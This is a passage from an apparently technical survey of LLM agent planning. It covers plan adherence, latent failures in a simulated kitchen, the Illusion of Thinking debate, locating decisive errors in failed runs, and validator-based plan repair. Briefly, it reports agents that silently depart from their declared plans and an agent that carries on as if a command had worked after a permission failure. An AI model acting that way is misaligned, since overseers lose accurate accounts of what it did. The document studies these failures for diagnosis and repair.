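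Whether a plan is good also depends on the executor. Splitting a human-written step into smaller ones often let the executor do something it had previously failed to do, but splitting steps that were already compact could make them harder to carry out.

### Executors that depart from the plan

The substitution test assumes that the executor tries to follow the plan, but the executor may not. For example, the hybrid agent in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* is free to ignore the plan in its prompt. The researchers used a program to check whether the agent's actions matched every step of the plan in order, allowing extra actions in between.

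According to the paper's summary, only 22% to 45% of runs kept the declared structure on household tasks in ALFWorld, web tasks in Mind2Web, and repairs to real software in SWE-bench Verified. The detailed results range more widely. Gemma-4-26B kept the structure in 12.1% of SWE-bench runs, while the rates on WebArena, a fourth set of tasks, were between 42% and 68%.

These rates are low partly because the measure is strict and counts skipping even one step as losing the structure. An agent that follows each step with probability 0.8 would follow all of a six-step plan only 26% of the time, close to the 27.4% that DeepSeek-V4 achieved in ALFWorld, where its plans averaged 6.2 steps. Departing from a plan may also be sensible, as when an agent finds the object it needs earlier than planned. The check is also unreliable. Two human reviewers agreed with each other at only 0.35, on a scale where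 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the program agreed with them about as well.

The study also includes four executors that control the order of the work themselves. One follows a fixed plan, one revises the plan after each step, one assigns subgoals to separate workers, and one tries several plans and has a judge keep the best result. The table shows DeepSeek-V4's success rates.

| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
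|---|---|---|
| ReAct without a plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| ReAct with the plan in its prompt | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Fixed plan | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Plan revised after each step | 63.3% | 39.5% |
| Subgoals assigned to workers | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Several plans tried | 91.8% | 40.0% |
| Model chose among the four executors | 72.1% | 41.5% |

The paper's headline gains are about 44 percentage points on ALFWorld and 8 on SWE-bench Verified. Both compare ReAct, with the plan in its prompt, to the executor that turned out best on that set of tasks. When the model had to choose an executor in advance, it gained only about 24 and 5.5 points. Its choices suited individual tasks no better than the same choices shuffled at random.

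Trying several plans also gives the agent several chances to succeed. Running ReAct three times and having the same judge pick the best result narrowed the gap, but the search executor still led by 12 to 38 percentage points in ALFWorld, depending on the model.

Following the plan explains only a small part of the gain. The fixed-plan executor enforces its plan as strictly as the executor that assigns subgoals, but it scored 55.6% in ALFWorld, while the subgoal executor scored 84.0%. Each executor also produces its own kind of plan, so the comparison changes both the plan and its execution. It shows that agent design matters a great deal, but it doesn't isolate the executor's effect as a substitution test would.

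Reading the plans would not have revealed this. A model judge gave DeepSeek-V4's plans for ReAct an average score of 2.84 out of 3, and 48% of those runs succeeded. Plans for the search executor scored lower, at 2.53, but 91% of those runs succeeded. Within each type of executor, a plan's score was at most weakly correlated with success (0.18 or less). Most plans scored near the top of the scale, which limits how strong the correlation could be. Even so, a tester can't rule out the planner as the cause of a failure just because its plans look good.

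### Latent failures in a simulated kitchen

A reliable executor that reports only blocked actions can also make a bad plan look good. The Mara plan finishes without an error message, but it contains a latent failure, an error that defeats the goal without stopping the plan.

Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, built a kitchen simulator that looks for such failures. It has 77 actions and 262 objects and keeps a record of each object's properties, condition and location. For every action, the simulator does the following:

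1. It checks the preconditions and records an immediate failure if one doesn't hold, for example if the agent tries to pick up an egg while already holding a bowl.
2. It updates the condition of everything the action affects. If raw chicken touches a cutting board, the board becomes contaminated.
3. It passes hidden conditions on. If the agent then cuts lettuce on that board, the lettuce becomes contaminated too.

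After the last step, the simulator checks the final state for problems the plan left unresolved, such as contaminated food that the agent served uncooked or an oven it left on. It counts a failure as irreversible if no later action could fix it. Contaminating a salad is irreversible because nothing can make the salad safe again, but forgetting to salt a soup is not, because the agent can still add the salt later.

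Six models wrote complete plans for 100 cooking tasks. The table shows the percentage of plans in each category, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a prompt to simulate consequences in advance.

| Model | No errors | Latent failure | Irreversible failure | No errors, with simulation | Latent failure, with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 32 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 56 | 24 | 54 | 17 |
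| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 29 | 28 | 52 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 48 | 36 | 26 | 35 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 46 | 34 | 1 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 52 | 45 | 0 | 43 |

Fewer than 20% of any model's plans were free of errors, partly because the plans are long. The tasks average about 27 actions, and Gemini 3 Flash made about 2.5 errors per plan, or one for every 11 actions. The simulator is also strict. The most common immediate failures came from ignoring the agent's physical limits, especially that it can hold only one object at a time. Others, such as opening a refrigerator that is already open, would do no harm in a real kitchen. The latent failures are more worrying. In one of GPT-5.4's plans, the agent handles raw bacon, touches bread without washing its hands, and leaves the stove on.

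Lu and colleagues' remedy is a prompt called counterfactual foresight simulation. Before committing to each action, the model predicts how the action will change the kitchen, checks for violations and hazards, and revises the action if it finds any. With this prompt, the model's bacon plan included handling the bread first and turning off the stove.

The method reduced latent failures per plan by 69% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the share of Opus plans with at least one latent failure fell only from 29% to 20%, so much of Opus's improvement came from fewer failures in each faulty plan. Qwen and Llama improved only slightly.

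Tracking the state and checking for hazards prevent different kinds of failure. When GPT-5.4 only tracked the state, its immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, while latent failures stayed at about 1.1. When it only made safety checks, latent failures halved, but immediate ones hardly changed. A model can correctly track which surfaces the chicken has touched and still not check whether that creates a hazard. An agent for other work would probably need a prompt that directs it to the hazards of that work.

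Feedback during execution didn't reduce latent failures. A ReAct agent that received the simulator's updates after every action had almost no immediate failures (0.06 per plan), but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The updates didn't reveal latent hazards, and the extra actions the agent took while replanning created more opportunities for latent failures.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

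The best-known argument about planning and execution concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper that tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable size. In Tower of Hanoi, one of the four, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

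The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, around eight to ten disks for Tower of Hanoi. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The Apple researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on reasoning. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the collapse came from how the researchers had set up and scored the tests.

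#### Output limits

Lawsen first objects that long solutions strain the limit on a model's output. But by his own estimate of ten tokens per move, a solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. He cites a model that broke off its list "to avoid making this too long".

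That may explain some failures, but on eight-disk puzzles the models typically made a wrong move around move 50 of 255 rather than choosing to stop. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the idea directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks.

#### Impossible puzzles

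Lawsen's second objection is correct. The Apple team included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution and counted them as failures. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs.

Some failures occurred on small puzzles that can be solved, so the impossible puzzles don't explain them. With three pairs and a boat for two, the solution takes 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong as early as the fourth. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble at that size. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves lead to a solution. So the early failures seem to reflect weaknesses in particular models more than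 a general limit, and a longer solution isn't necessarily harder to find.

#### Slips in execution

In Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate per move can produce a sharp collapse without any change in how a model reasons, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that solves five disks 90% of the time, with the same small chance of error on every move, would solve eight disks 42% of the time and ten disks 3% of the time.

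Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't remove these slips, because the total number of moves stays the same. The running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues also shows that execution can deteriorate over a long run even when the model doesn't have to plan.

Together, the two sides ran something close to a substitution test. Shojaee and colleagues put a complete algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, but the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, so a good plan didn't help their execution. Lawsen did the reverse, asking several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy, so their own plans worked when a computer carried them out. These results suggest that execution is the main cause of the collapse in Tower of Hanoi.

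This evidence is limited, though. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models could have recalled the program instead of working it out. The Apple team also supplied an algorithm for another puzzle, Checker Jumping, and it didn't help, but that algorithm only describes how to search for a solution, so the model still has to do the search. A constant error rate also doesn't explain why Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

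Even if these failures are only slips, they matter, because an agent that loses track of its disks can't finish the job. Seeing them as slips suggests letting the model write the procedure and having a program carry it out. Later evidence counts against the stronger claim that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier. In the 2026 planning tests described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks without any tools than the best classical planner did.

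### Sorting failures by reading the record

When substitution is impractical, researchers often read the records of failed runs and label what went wrong. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, did this with runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They use seven categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
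| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent carries on as if it had worked. |
| Instruction | The agent has to put a block in a bowl of a different colour but chooses the matching one. |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before the data transfer is complete. |
| Accumulated error | An early table includes deleted records, and every later analysis uses it. |
| False assumption | The agent enters a made-up name in a form after an instruction not to invent personal details. |
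| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent filters for new items but later puts a renewed one in the cart. |
| Memory limitation | Earlier figures drop out of the agent's context. |

The first four categories, which the researchers call process-level risks, made up 72.5% of failures. The other three, design-level risks, made up 27.5%. The process-level group contains both planning errors and unnoticed execution failures, so this split does not separate the planner from the executor. One run can also belong to several categories, which the percentages don't show.

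Reviewers applied the labels fairly consistently. On 40 failed runs, two experts had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.61, and the model that labelled the full set reached 0.84 with one human reviewer. But agreement on a label doesn't show that fixing the labelled fault would have saved the run. The agent that deleted the backup too early may have planned the steps in the wrong order or carried out a correct plan in the wrong order. To find out which, an investigator has to compare the plan with the actions and find the step where that run went wrong.

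## Finding the step where a failed run went wrong

A failed run often contains many wrong steps, so an investigator needs a rule for deciding which one to blame. Most recent work uses the rule that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*:

1. Keep the run unchanged up to a step t where the agent made a mistake.
2. Replace the action at step t with a correct one.
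3. Let the rest of the run follow from the corrected action.
4. If the run now succeeds, step t is a decisive error. If several steps pass this test, blame the earliest.

### Why the first mistake is often not the decisive one

Qi, Yin and colleagues (*TrajDebug*, 2026) had three annotators mark every wrong step in 50 failed runs. All three agreed on 381 wrong steps, or 7.6 per run. Each run had one decisive error. The agents later repaired 62% of the other 331 errors, and 31% persisted to the end. The remaining 7% did no harm because no later step used the result.

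In one of the study's examples, a customer wants to change a flight booking and has $200 for extras such as an upgrade. The airline requires the same cabin class on every flight in a booking.

| Step | What the agent did | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Ignored the customer's preferred hours in a flight search | No, the next turn still produced a suitable flight |
| 13 | Left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations | No, the later upgrade plan would have failed anyway |
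| 25 | Offered to upgrade only the outbound flight | Yes, the airline's rules make this impossible |
| 27 | Submitted the upgrade, which the system priced as business class both ways, so the payment failed | No, this follows from step 25 |
| 33–43 | Kept retrying the payment | No, this also follows from step 25 |

The first mistake is at step 9 and the first failed payment at step 27, but the decisive error lies between them.

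Taken literally, the definition can count a mistake as decisive even if the agent later corrected it. Zhang and colleagues assume that the actions after step t are adjusted to be correct, which would make step 9 decisive because a run with no later mistakes succeeds. Qi and colleagues therefore told their annotators to ignore mistakes that the agent later corrects or that never affect the outcome. A correction can still come too late, so their automated method treats a corrected mistake as a possible cause of the failure if the correction took more than half of the run.

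### Chance and joint causes

Language models don't continue a run the same way every time, so one successful rerun proves little. Suppose a rerun succeeds 20% of the time whichever step the investigator corrects. After correcting five different steps, with one rerun each, the investigator has a 67% chance of seeing at least one success and blaming a step whose correction made no difference. A fairer test would be to rerun many times from each point, with and without the correction, and compare the success rates.

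*HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) defines the step where a run went wrong as the earliest step that could be replaced with one from which the run can succeed. The formula doesn't require the original step to be wrong, so one lucky rerun from the first step would be enough for that step to count as the error. In a plan-and-execute agent the first step is usually the plan, so this definition would attribute almost every failure to the planner.

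Other failures have several causes, so correcting just one is not enough. In the Mara run, correcting only the keyword search would return all four rescue scenes, including the one with the dog, and the agent would answer four. Removing only the dog scene would change the answer to one. Neither correction gives the right answer of three, but replacing the whole plan would. Whether this run has a decisive error therefore depends on whether the log records the plan as one step or several. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* that their method looks for a single cause and may not suit failures that build up from many small deviations.

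### What each method costs

Most methods for finding the decisive error are compared on Who&When, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues published with their definition. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on questions that require searching the web. A program assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, whose logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have 5 to 130 steps. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They judged from the logs alone what a correction would have achieved, without rerunning the agents.

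Wang and colleagues compared the average number of tokens that different methods use per log:

| Method | Long logs (Magentic-One) | Short logs |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 21,581 | 5,833 |
| Halve the log repeatedly | 34,659 | 5,226 |
| Read step by step | 87,720 | 6,533 |
| Build a dependency graph | 55,085 | 19,504 |
| Rerun the task repeatedly | 431,620 | 116,660 |

#### Reading the log

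The simplest method gives a model the whole log and asks it to name the agent and the step. On long logs, the model may settle on a plausible cause before looking at all the evidence. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, using 50 records with a median length of 286,000 tokens. Prompting Claude Opus 4.8 three more times to look for unread evidence raised its score from 0.471 to 0.608. GPT-5.5 improved just as much when the prompt only asked it to reconsider. On the short Who&When logs, where little was left to read, the extra searching lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437.

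In halving, the model picks which half of the log contains the mistake, discards the other half and repeats until one step remains. A log of 128 steps takes only seven decisions, but a discarded half may contain the evidence needed to recognise the mistake.

Step-by-step reading stops at the first step the model flags as wrong. In the airline run, a model that correctly flagged the mistake at step 9 would therefore identify the wrong step as decisive. Zhang and colleagues also tried having the model first read the whole log to identify the agent responsible, then check only that agent's steps. This combined method found the decisive step in 12.3% of the long logs, compared with 7.9% for step-by-step reading alone, but it used about 149,000 tokens per log.

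#### Building a dependency graph first

A dependency graph, like the arrow diagrams of the Mara and Super Bowl plans, helps an investigator separate the source of an error from its consequences. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model draws the graph, picks out suspicious steps, and traces where each problem came from and which later steps relied on it. It then judges which correction would have made the run succeed.

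In their example, the agents had to count the films that two rankings have in common:

- At step 12, the WebSurfer agent retrieves one of the rankings. *Demon Slayer* is tenth, with *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it.
- At step 16, the Assistant agent compares the rankings but puts *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and leaves out *Demon Slayer*.
- At step 19, the run reports five shared films. The correct number is six.

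The graph connects the steps as 12 → 16 → 19. Step 12 is correct because the retrieved ranking contains the right information. Correcting either step 16 or step 19 would make the run succeed, but step 16 is the decisive error because it comes first. If the retrieved ranking had omitted *Demon Slayer*, step 12 would have been the decisive error, and the error at step 16 would only have followed from it.

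The arrows themselves seem to help. When Deng and colleagues hid the arrows that trace the error but kept the same suspicious steps, the model found 40.2% of the decisive steps, down from 52.7%.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *AgentEval*, use a simpler rule. A model scores each step, and a step with a low score counts as a root cause unless a step that feeds into it also scored low. On 150 runs, this found the root cause 72% of the time, compared with 38% when the same model scored the steps without a graph. These runs averaged only four to six steps, so the score says little about long logs. The wrong attributions had three causes:

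- In 41%, several branches with separate errors met at one step. This could happen in the Super Bowl plan if the agent got both quarterbacks' statistics wrong.
- In 33%, the error had passed through a long chain, with the true cause at least three steps back.
- In 26%, the true cause had a borderline score, just high enough to escape suspicion.

The wrong answers were usually close, with 72% of them no more than one arrow from the true cause.

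#### Rerunning with corrections

Reruns can test a suspected cause directly, but testing every step of a long run is expensive. Zhu and colleagues reduce the number of tests by comparing the failed run with a successful one:

1. Run the same task up to eight times, until there is at least one success and one failure.
2. Match the steps that the two runs share and draw the dependencies between steps.
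3. Work backwards from the correct answer to the nearest step that both runs share.
4. Correct the failed run's differing steps after that point, one at a time, and rerun from each.
5. Stop when a rerun succeeds. Otherwise, move further back and repeat.

With Qwen3-8B, this method found a correction that led to a successful rerun for 64.6% of failures on MATH500, a set of maths problems, and for 53.4% on KodCode, a set of programming tasks. The better of two earlier methods reached 30.9% and 16.8%. The graph helped most on longer runs. It raised the score by 18.6 percentage points on KodCode, where runs averaged 18 steps, but lowered it by 4.5 points on GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems with runs of about eight steps.

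These percentages don't measure agreement with human labels, and some of the successes may be luck. The method keeps only tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts, so a rerun could succeed even if the correction did nothing.

### Accuracy on Who&When

The table shows how often each method named the right agent and the exact step without seeing the task's correct answer. The 2025 methods used GPT-4o. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-4o; it traces errors along dependencies and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Deng and colleagues report only combined results, and the table gives those for GLM-5.2. The other combined figures are averages weighted by the number of logs.

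| Method | Agent: short logs | Agent: long logs | Agent: all | Step: short logs | Step: long logs | Step: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 23.7% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 14.4% |
| Whole log (2025) | 51.1% | 53.4% | 51.9% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| Halving (2025) | 30.1% | 36.2% | 32.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 13.5% |
| Step by step (2025) | 26.0% | 32.8% | 28.1% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 13.2% |
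| Wang and colleagues (2026) | 68.8% | 72.4% | 69.9% | 45.6% | 29.3% | 40.5% |
| Liao and colleagues (2026) | 66.7% | 74.1% | 69.0% | 50.0% | 32.8% | 44.6% |
| Deng and colleagues (2026) | – | – | 72.3% | – | – | 52.7% |

In 2025, all three methods were worse than random guessing at finding the exact step in short logs. By late 2026, the best method found it in about half of all logs. Better methods account for much of this progress, since Liao and colleagues more than tripled the earlier step scores with GPT-4o. Newer models also help. The halving method found the exact step 13.5% of the time with GPT-4o and 31.5% of the time when Deng and colleagues repeated it with GLM-5.2.

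Many wrong answers are off by only one step. When GLM-5.2 read the whole log, it found the exact step only 17.9% of the time but came within one step 46.7% of the time. Deng and colleagues' method improved only from 52.7% to 57.1% when answers one step away were also counted. For a developer willing to check the neighbouring steps, the cheap method of reading the whole log is therefore more useful than its exact-step score suggests.

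The decisive step is still hard to find in long runs. On logs of 33 to 130 steps, Deng and colleagues' method found it only 17.2% of the time. Qi and colleagues' method reached 24.4% on coding runs that averaged 120 steps. Accuracy is much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose creators planted errors in the runs. On 300 of its text-only runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the step 80.3% of the time, compared with 69.7% for reading the whole log. Those runs are mostly short, and planted errors leave less room for dispute about which step is to blame.

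### How many failures begin in the plan

To measure how often planning is at fault, researchers have to classify the decisive errors in a dataset, and annotators have to agree about them. Qi and colleagues met both requirements for TrajErrBench, a set of 486 failed runs. The agreement scores below are corrected for chance.

| Runs | Decisive errors in planning | Decisive errors in reasoning | Agreement on the step | Agreement on the type |
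|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 customer-service runs | 14.8% | 60.7% | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 86 coding runs | 15.6% | 57.1% | 0.67 | 0.42 |

The agreement on coding runs was lower than it looks. The annotators labelled 110 of these runs, but the researchers left out 24 in which no two annotators chose the same step. Across all 110, two annotators would have agreed only about 52% of the time. The annotators had also seen suggestions from three language models, which may have steered them towards the same answers.

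The share of decisive errors attributed to planning depends heavily on how planning is distinguished from reasoning. In the coding runs, 40.7% of decisive errors were wrong choices, often about how to implement a change. Qi and colleagues count these as reasoning errors, but choosing an approach could just as well count as planning. Counting them as planning errors would raise planning's share to about 55%.

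Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of the errors in Who&When were planning errors. In the Magentic-One logs, the WebSurfer, which browses the web, made more decisive errors than any other agent, including the Orchestrator, which directs the work. But it can be unclear which of the two was at fault. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which the Orchestrator noted a limit of a five-minute walk at step 14 and the WebSurfer overlooked it at step 16. They consider it ambiguous whether the instruction or its execution caused the failure. The experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these cases by discussion, so the final labels don't show how often they would have agreed independently.

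Guo and colleagues attribute 25% of failures to planning: 12% to misreading the goal, 8% to missing steps and 5% to steps in the wrong order. These are shares of failures in general, not of decisive errors. On a separate set of runs, pairs of annotators agreed on the root cause 81% of the time.

These datasets therefore provide little support for the claim that most failures begin in the plan. The share that do might be higher for agents that must write a full plan before acting, which the TrajErrBench tasks don't require. To measure this share, researchers would need failed runs from such agents, a definition of planning fixed in advance, and annotators who label the runs independently.

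## Checking and repairing a plan

Finding the faulty step in a failed run lets someone repair it, but checking a plan before it runs usually takes less effort and can prevent irreversible actions. The best available check depends on the task. If the task has formal rules, a program can check the whole plan; otherwise, an agent has to rely on a model's judgement, quoted evidence or error messages from its tools.

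### Running a plan through a validator

If the task has a PDDL description, the planner and a validator can work in a loop:

1. The planner writes a plan.
2. The validator starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order. If an action's preconditions hold, it applies the effects and moves on.
3. If a precondition doesn't hold, the validator stops and reports the action and the unmet precondition.
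4. If every action passes, the validator checks the goal and reports any part that the plan leaves undone.
5. The planner receives the report and tries again. If no plan has passed after a set number of rounds, the agent stops without acting.

In the three-block task, A starts on B and the goal is to have B on A. The loop might go like this:

| Round | Plan | Validator's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up B, stack B on A | Action 1 fails because B is not clear |
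| 2 | Unstack A from B, pick up B, stack B on A | Action 2 fails because the hand is not empty |
| 3 | Unstack A from B, put A down, pick up B, stack B on A | Valid |

The second plan fixes the reported fault but leaves A in the hand. The validator couldn't have reported this problem in round 1, because an impossible action produces no state in which to check the next action. All three rounds take place before any block moves, so the mistakes do no harm.

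### LLM-Modulo

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general design around this loop, called LLM-Modulo. A language model suggests plans, and outside checkers called critics decide whether to accept them. Hard critics check requirements such as preconditions, deadlines and budgets, and a plan must satisfy all of them. Soft critics judge matters such as style and may be language models. A controller combines the objections into the next prompt. People help write the formal rules once for each domain and clarify the request once for each problem, but take no part in the individual rounds.

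With a validator as the critic, models of the GPT-4 era solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks and 70% of Logistics tasks within 15 rounds. They solved only about 10% of tasks in Mystery Blocksworld, where the names are misleading. GPT-4 solved about 4% of these tasks in a single attempt, so 15 independent attempts would have solved about 48%. The actual result was much lower, probably because the model failed some tasks every time, and a validator can't fix that unless the planner eventually produces a valid plan.

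Kambhampati and colleagues' claim that language models can't plan by themselves no longer fits the evidence, since Gemini 3.1 Pro has outperformed the best classical planner on a set of hard tasks. A validator is still useful, because a planner that is right 97% of the time writes three bad plans in every hundred, and a validator can identify them. As Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge, it can guarantee only that a plan follows the rules it checks, so if those rules omit a budget, it will accept a plan that exceeds the budget.

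### Having a classical planner write the plan

The language model can also only translate the request into PDDL and leave the planning to a classical planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. One model call turns the request into a structured description and then into PDDL files. A classical planner looks for a plan, and a validator reports any problems. A coordinating model reads these reports and chooses a specialised prompt to repair the files, such as one for syntax errors or one for missing constraints. After at most four rounds, another call translates the plan into plain English.

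The table compares success rates with and without this system. The PlanBench figures are averages over four sets of tasks, and the Sokoban figures cover only hard puzzles.

| Model | PlanBench, model alone | PlanBench, with PDDL | Sokoban, model alone | Sokoban, with PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 91.6% | about 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 89.7% | 78% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 97.5% | – | – |
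| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.6% | 97.8% | 76% | 68% |

GPT-5-mini gained 15 points on PlanBench, while Gemini 3 Flash had almost no room to improve. GPT-5.4 scored low on its own, which is odd for a newer and larger model than GPT-5-mini. It may have run with little reasoning, in which case its 70-point gain is weak evidence of how much PDDL helps a model that reasons at length. The scores are also approximate, because GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched the reference answer. When it judged the same GPT-5.4 results three times, the success rate on one set of tasks varied by 12 points.

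Translation made both Gemini models worse on Sokoban, so it can introduce errors that a model planning directly would avoid. In the three-block task, for example, suppose the model writes a PDDL file in which all three blocks stand on the table, leaving out the fact that A is on B. A classical planner will then return "pick up B, stack B on A". The validator will accept this plan because it checks the plan against the same file, but the plan will fail at the first step because A is on top of B.

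La Malfa and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind in a trip-planning benchmark. The reference answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, but GPT-5-mini counted it only towards the city of departure. Its schedules could be correct under that way of counting and still be marked wrong.

Giving the model a smaller part of the translation removes some errors. In *DUPLEX* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a person supplies the general rules in advance. A small model extracts only the objects, the starting facts and the goal from the request, and an ordinary program writes them into a PDDL file, which prevents syntax errors. If the classical planner finds no plan, a larger model uses the error report to repair the file. This repair would never start in the three-block example, because the planner finds a plan. A developer can look for errors that the planner doesn't report by testing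 the file with plans known to work or fail in the real environment. In this example, the two-action plan should fail, and the file is wrong if the plan passes.

### Corrections collected in advance

Sometimes a checker is available while developers build an agent but not when the agent runs. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) uses such a checker to improve the prompt. The model solves training tasks in a format that shows each reasoning step, including the actions it lists as possible. A simulator finds the first invalid action, and the method then adds the correct answer for that step to the prompt as a short example. If the model's plan went through a wall from square (3,4), the new example lists the moves that are possible from (3,4).

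Corrections from 60 training tasks raised DeepSeek V3's share of valid plans from 40% to 89% in a small two-room grid and from 50% to 68% in Blocksworld. In the grid, about 2,000 characters of corrections helped more than 20,000 characters of complete solutions, probably because the solutions mostly cover steps the model already gets right. Corrections can still help when some are wrong. In a maze, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote valid plans 57% of the time with accurate corrections and 36% of the time when half of them were random errors.

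In these experiments, a plan is "valid" if every action in it is possible, even if it doesn't reach the goal. In full Sokoban, where the player pushes a box, a legal push can leave the box stuck in a corner. The share of valid plans there rose from 19% to 46%, but the share that also reached the goal rose only from 13% to 20%.

### Asking the model to check its own plan

Without a checker, a model can review its own work, but early attempts often failed. In 2023, Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues had models review their answers to maths and common-sense questions without outside feedback. GPT-4 and Llama 2 became less accurate, partly because they replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a similar result for graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours. GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them, so it sometimes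 rejected a correct solution and ended with a wrong one.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results by having the model check its own plans in text, as a validator would. For each action, the model had to look up the preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state. If it found a fault, the plan and the critique went into the next planning prompt. On Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% with a majority vote over five critiques. With a real validator, it reached 91.5%.

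The researchers then simplified the critique prompt in stages, on 1,000 tasks with three to seven blocks:

| What the critique prompt contained | First plan correct | Correct after up to ten critiques |
|---|---|---|
| The rules and the three steps for each action | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| The three steps without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Only an instruction to verify each action | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| A general request to verify the plan by reasoning | 56.1% | 57.5% |

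A general request to check the plan achieved almost nothing, which may explain some of the earlier failures. The detailed method, however, needs explicit preconditions, which a maths question or a request to an office agent may not have. The method's most common error was accepting a bad plan, so a model's approval is weaker evidence than a validator's.

One explanation for failed self-correction is anchoring, in which a model sticks to an answer because it has already given it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models respond to errors in their own output and errors from elsewhere. Its "blind spot" measures errors that a model can catch in outside text but misses in its own. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Inserting a phrase that signals a correction shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average across models, so the models had much of the ability they needed but didn't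 use it. Anchoring differs from self-conditioning, in which old errors make new ones more likely. It also suggests a simple remedy, having a new call review the plan without being told that the same model wrote it.

Reasoning models can correct themselves while they work. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted errors in models' reasoning. Every model corrected some of them, but only the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy. On one set of maths problems, QwQ-32B Preview, another reasoning model, recovered about as well as two larger models without reasoning training.

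The evidence for newer models is less direct. Gemini 3 Flash solves nearly all the PlanBench tasks without outside help, so an extra review could add little. But in the SIMMER kitchen, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made far fewer errors when the prompt told them to simulate each action in advance, which suggests that strong models still skip useful checks unless prompted.

### Checking answers against quoted passages

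A question about a document has no preconditions to look up, but an agent can compare each intermediate result with the text. For the question "How many times did Mara save her brother?", the check could work like this:

1. For every rescue it finds, the executor returns the exact sentences it relied on.
2. A program searches the story for those sentences and rejects any that aren't there.
3. A new model call reads each quotation with the surrounding paragraphs and decides whether Mara gets her brother out of danger. It doesn't see the plan or the expected total.
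4. Another call reads the story section by section and looks for rescues missing from the list. These go through the same checks.
5. A program counts the rescues that passed.

Step 2 catches invented quotations, and step 3 removes the scene with the dog. Neither can find the scene with the guard, because they check only the listed passages and that scene isn't listed. Step 4 looks for missing passages by rereading the whole story, so it takes the most work.

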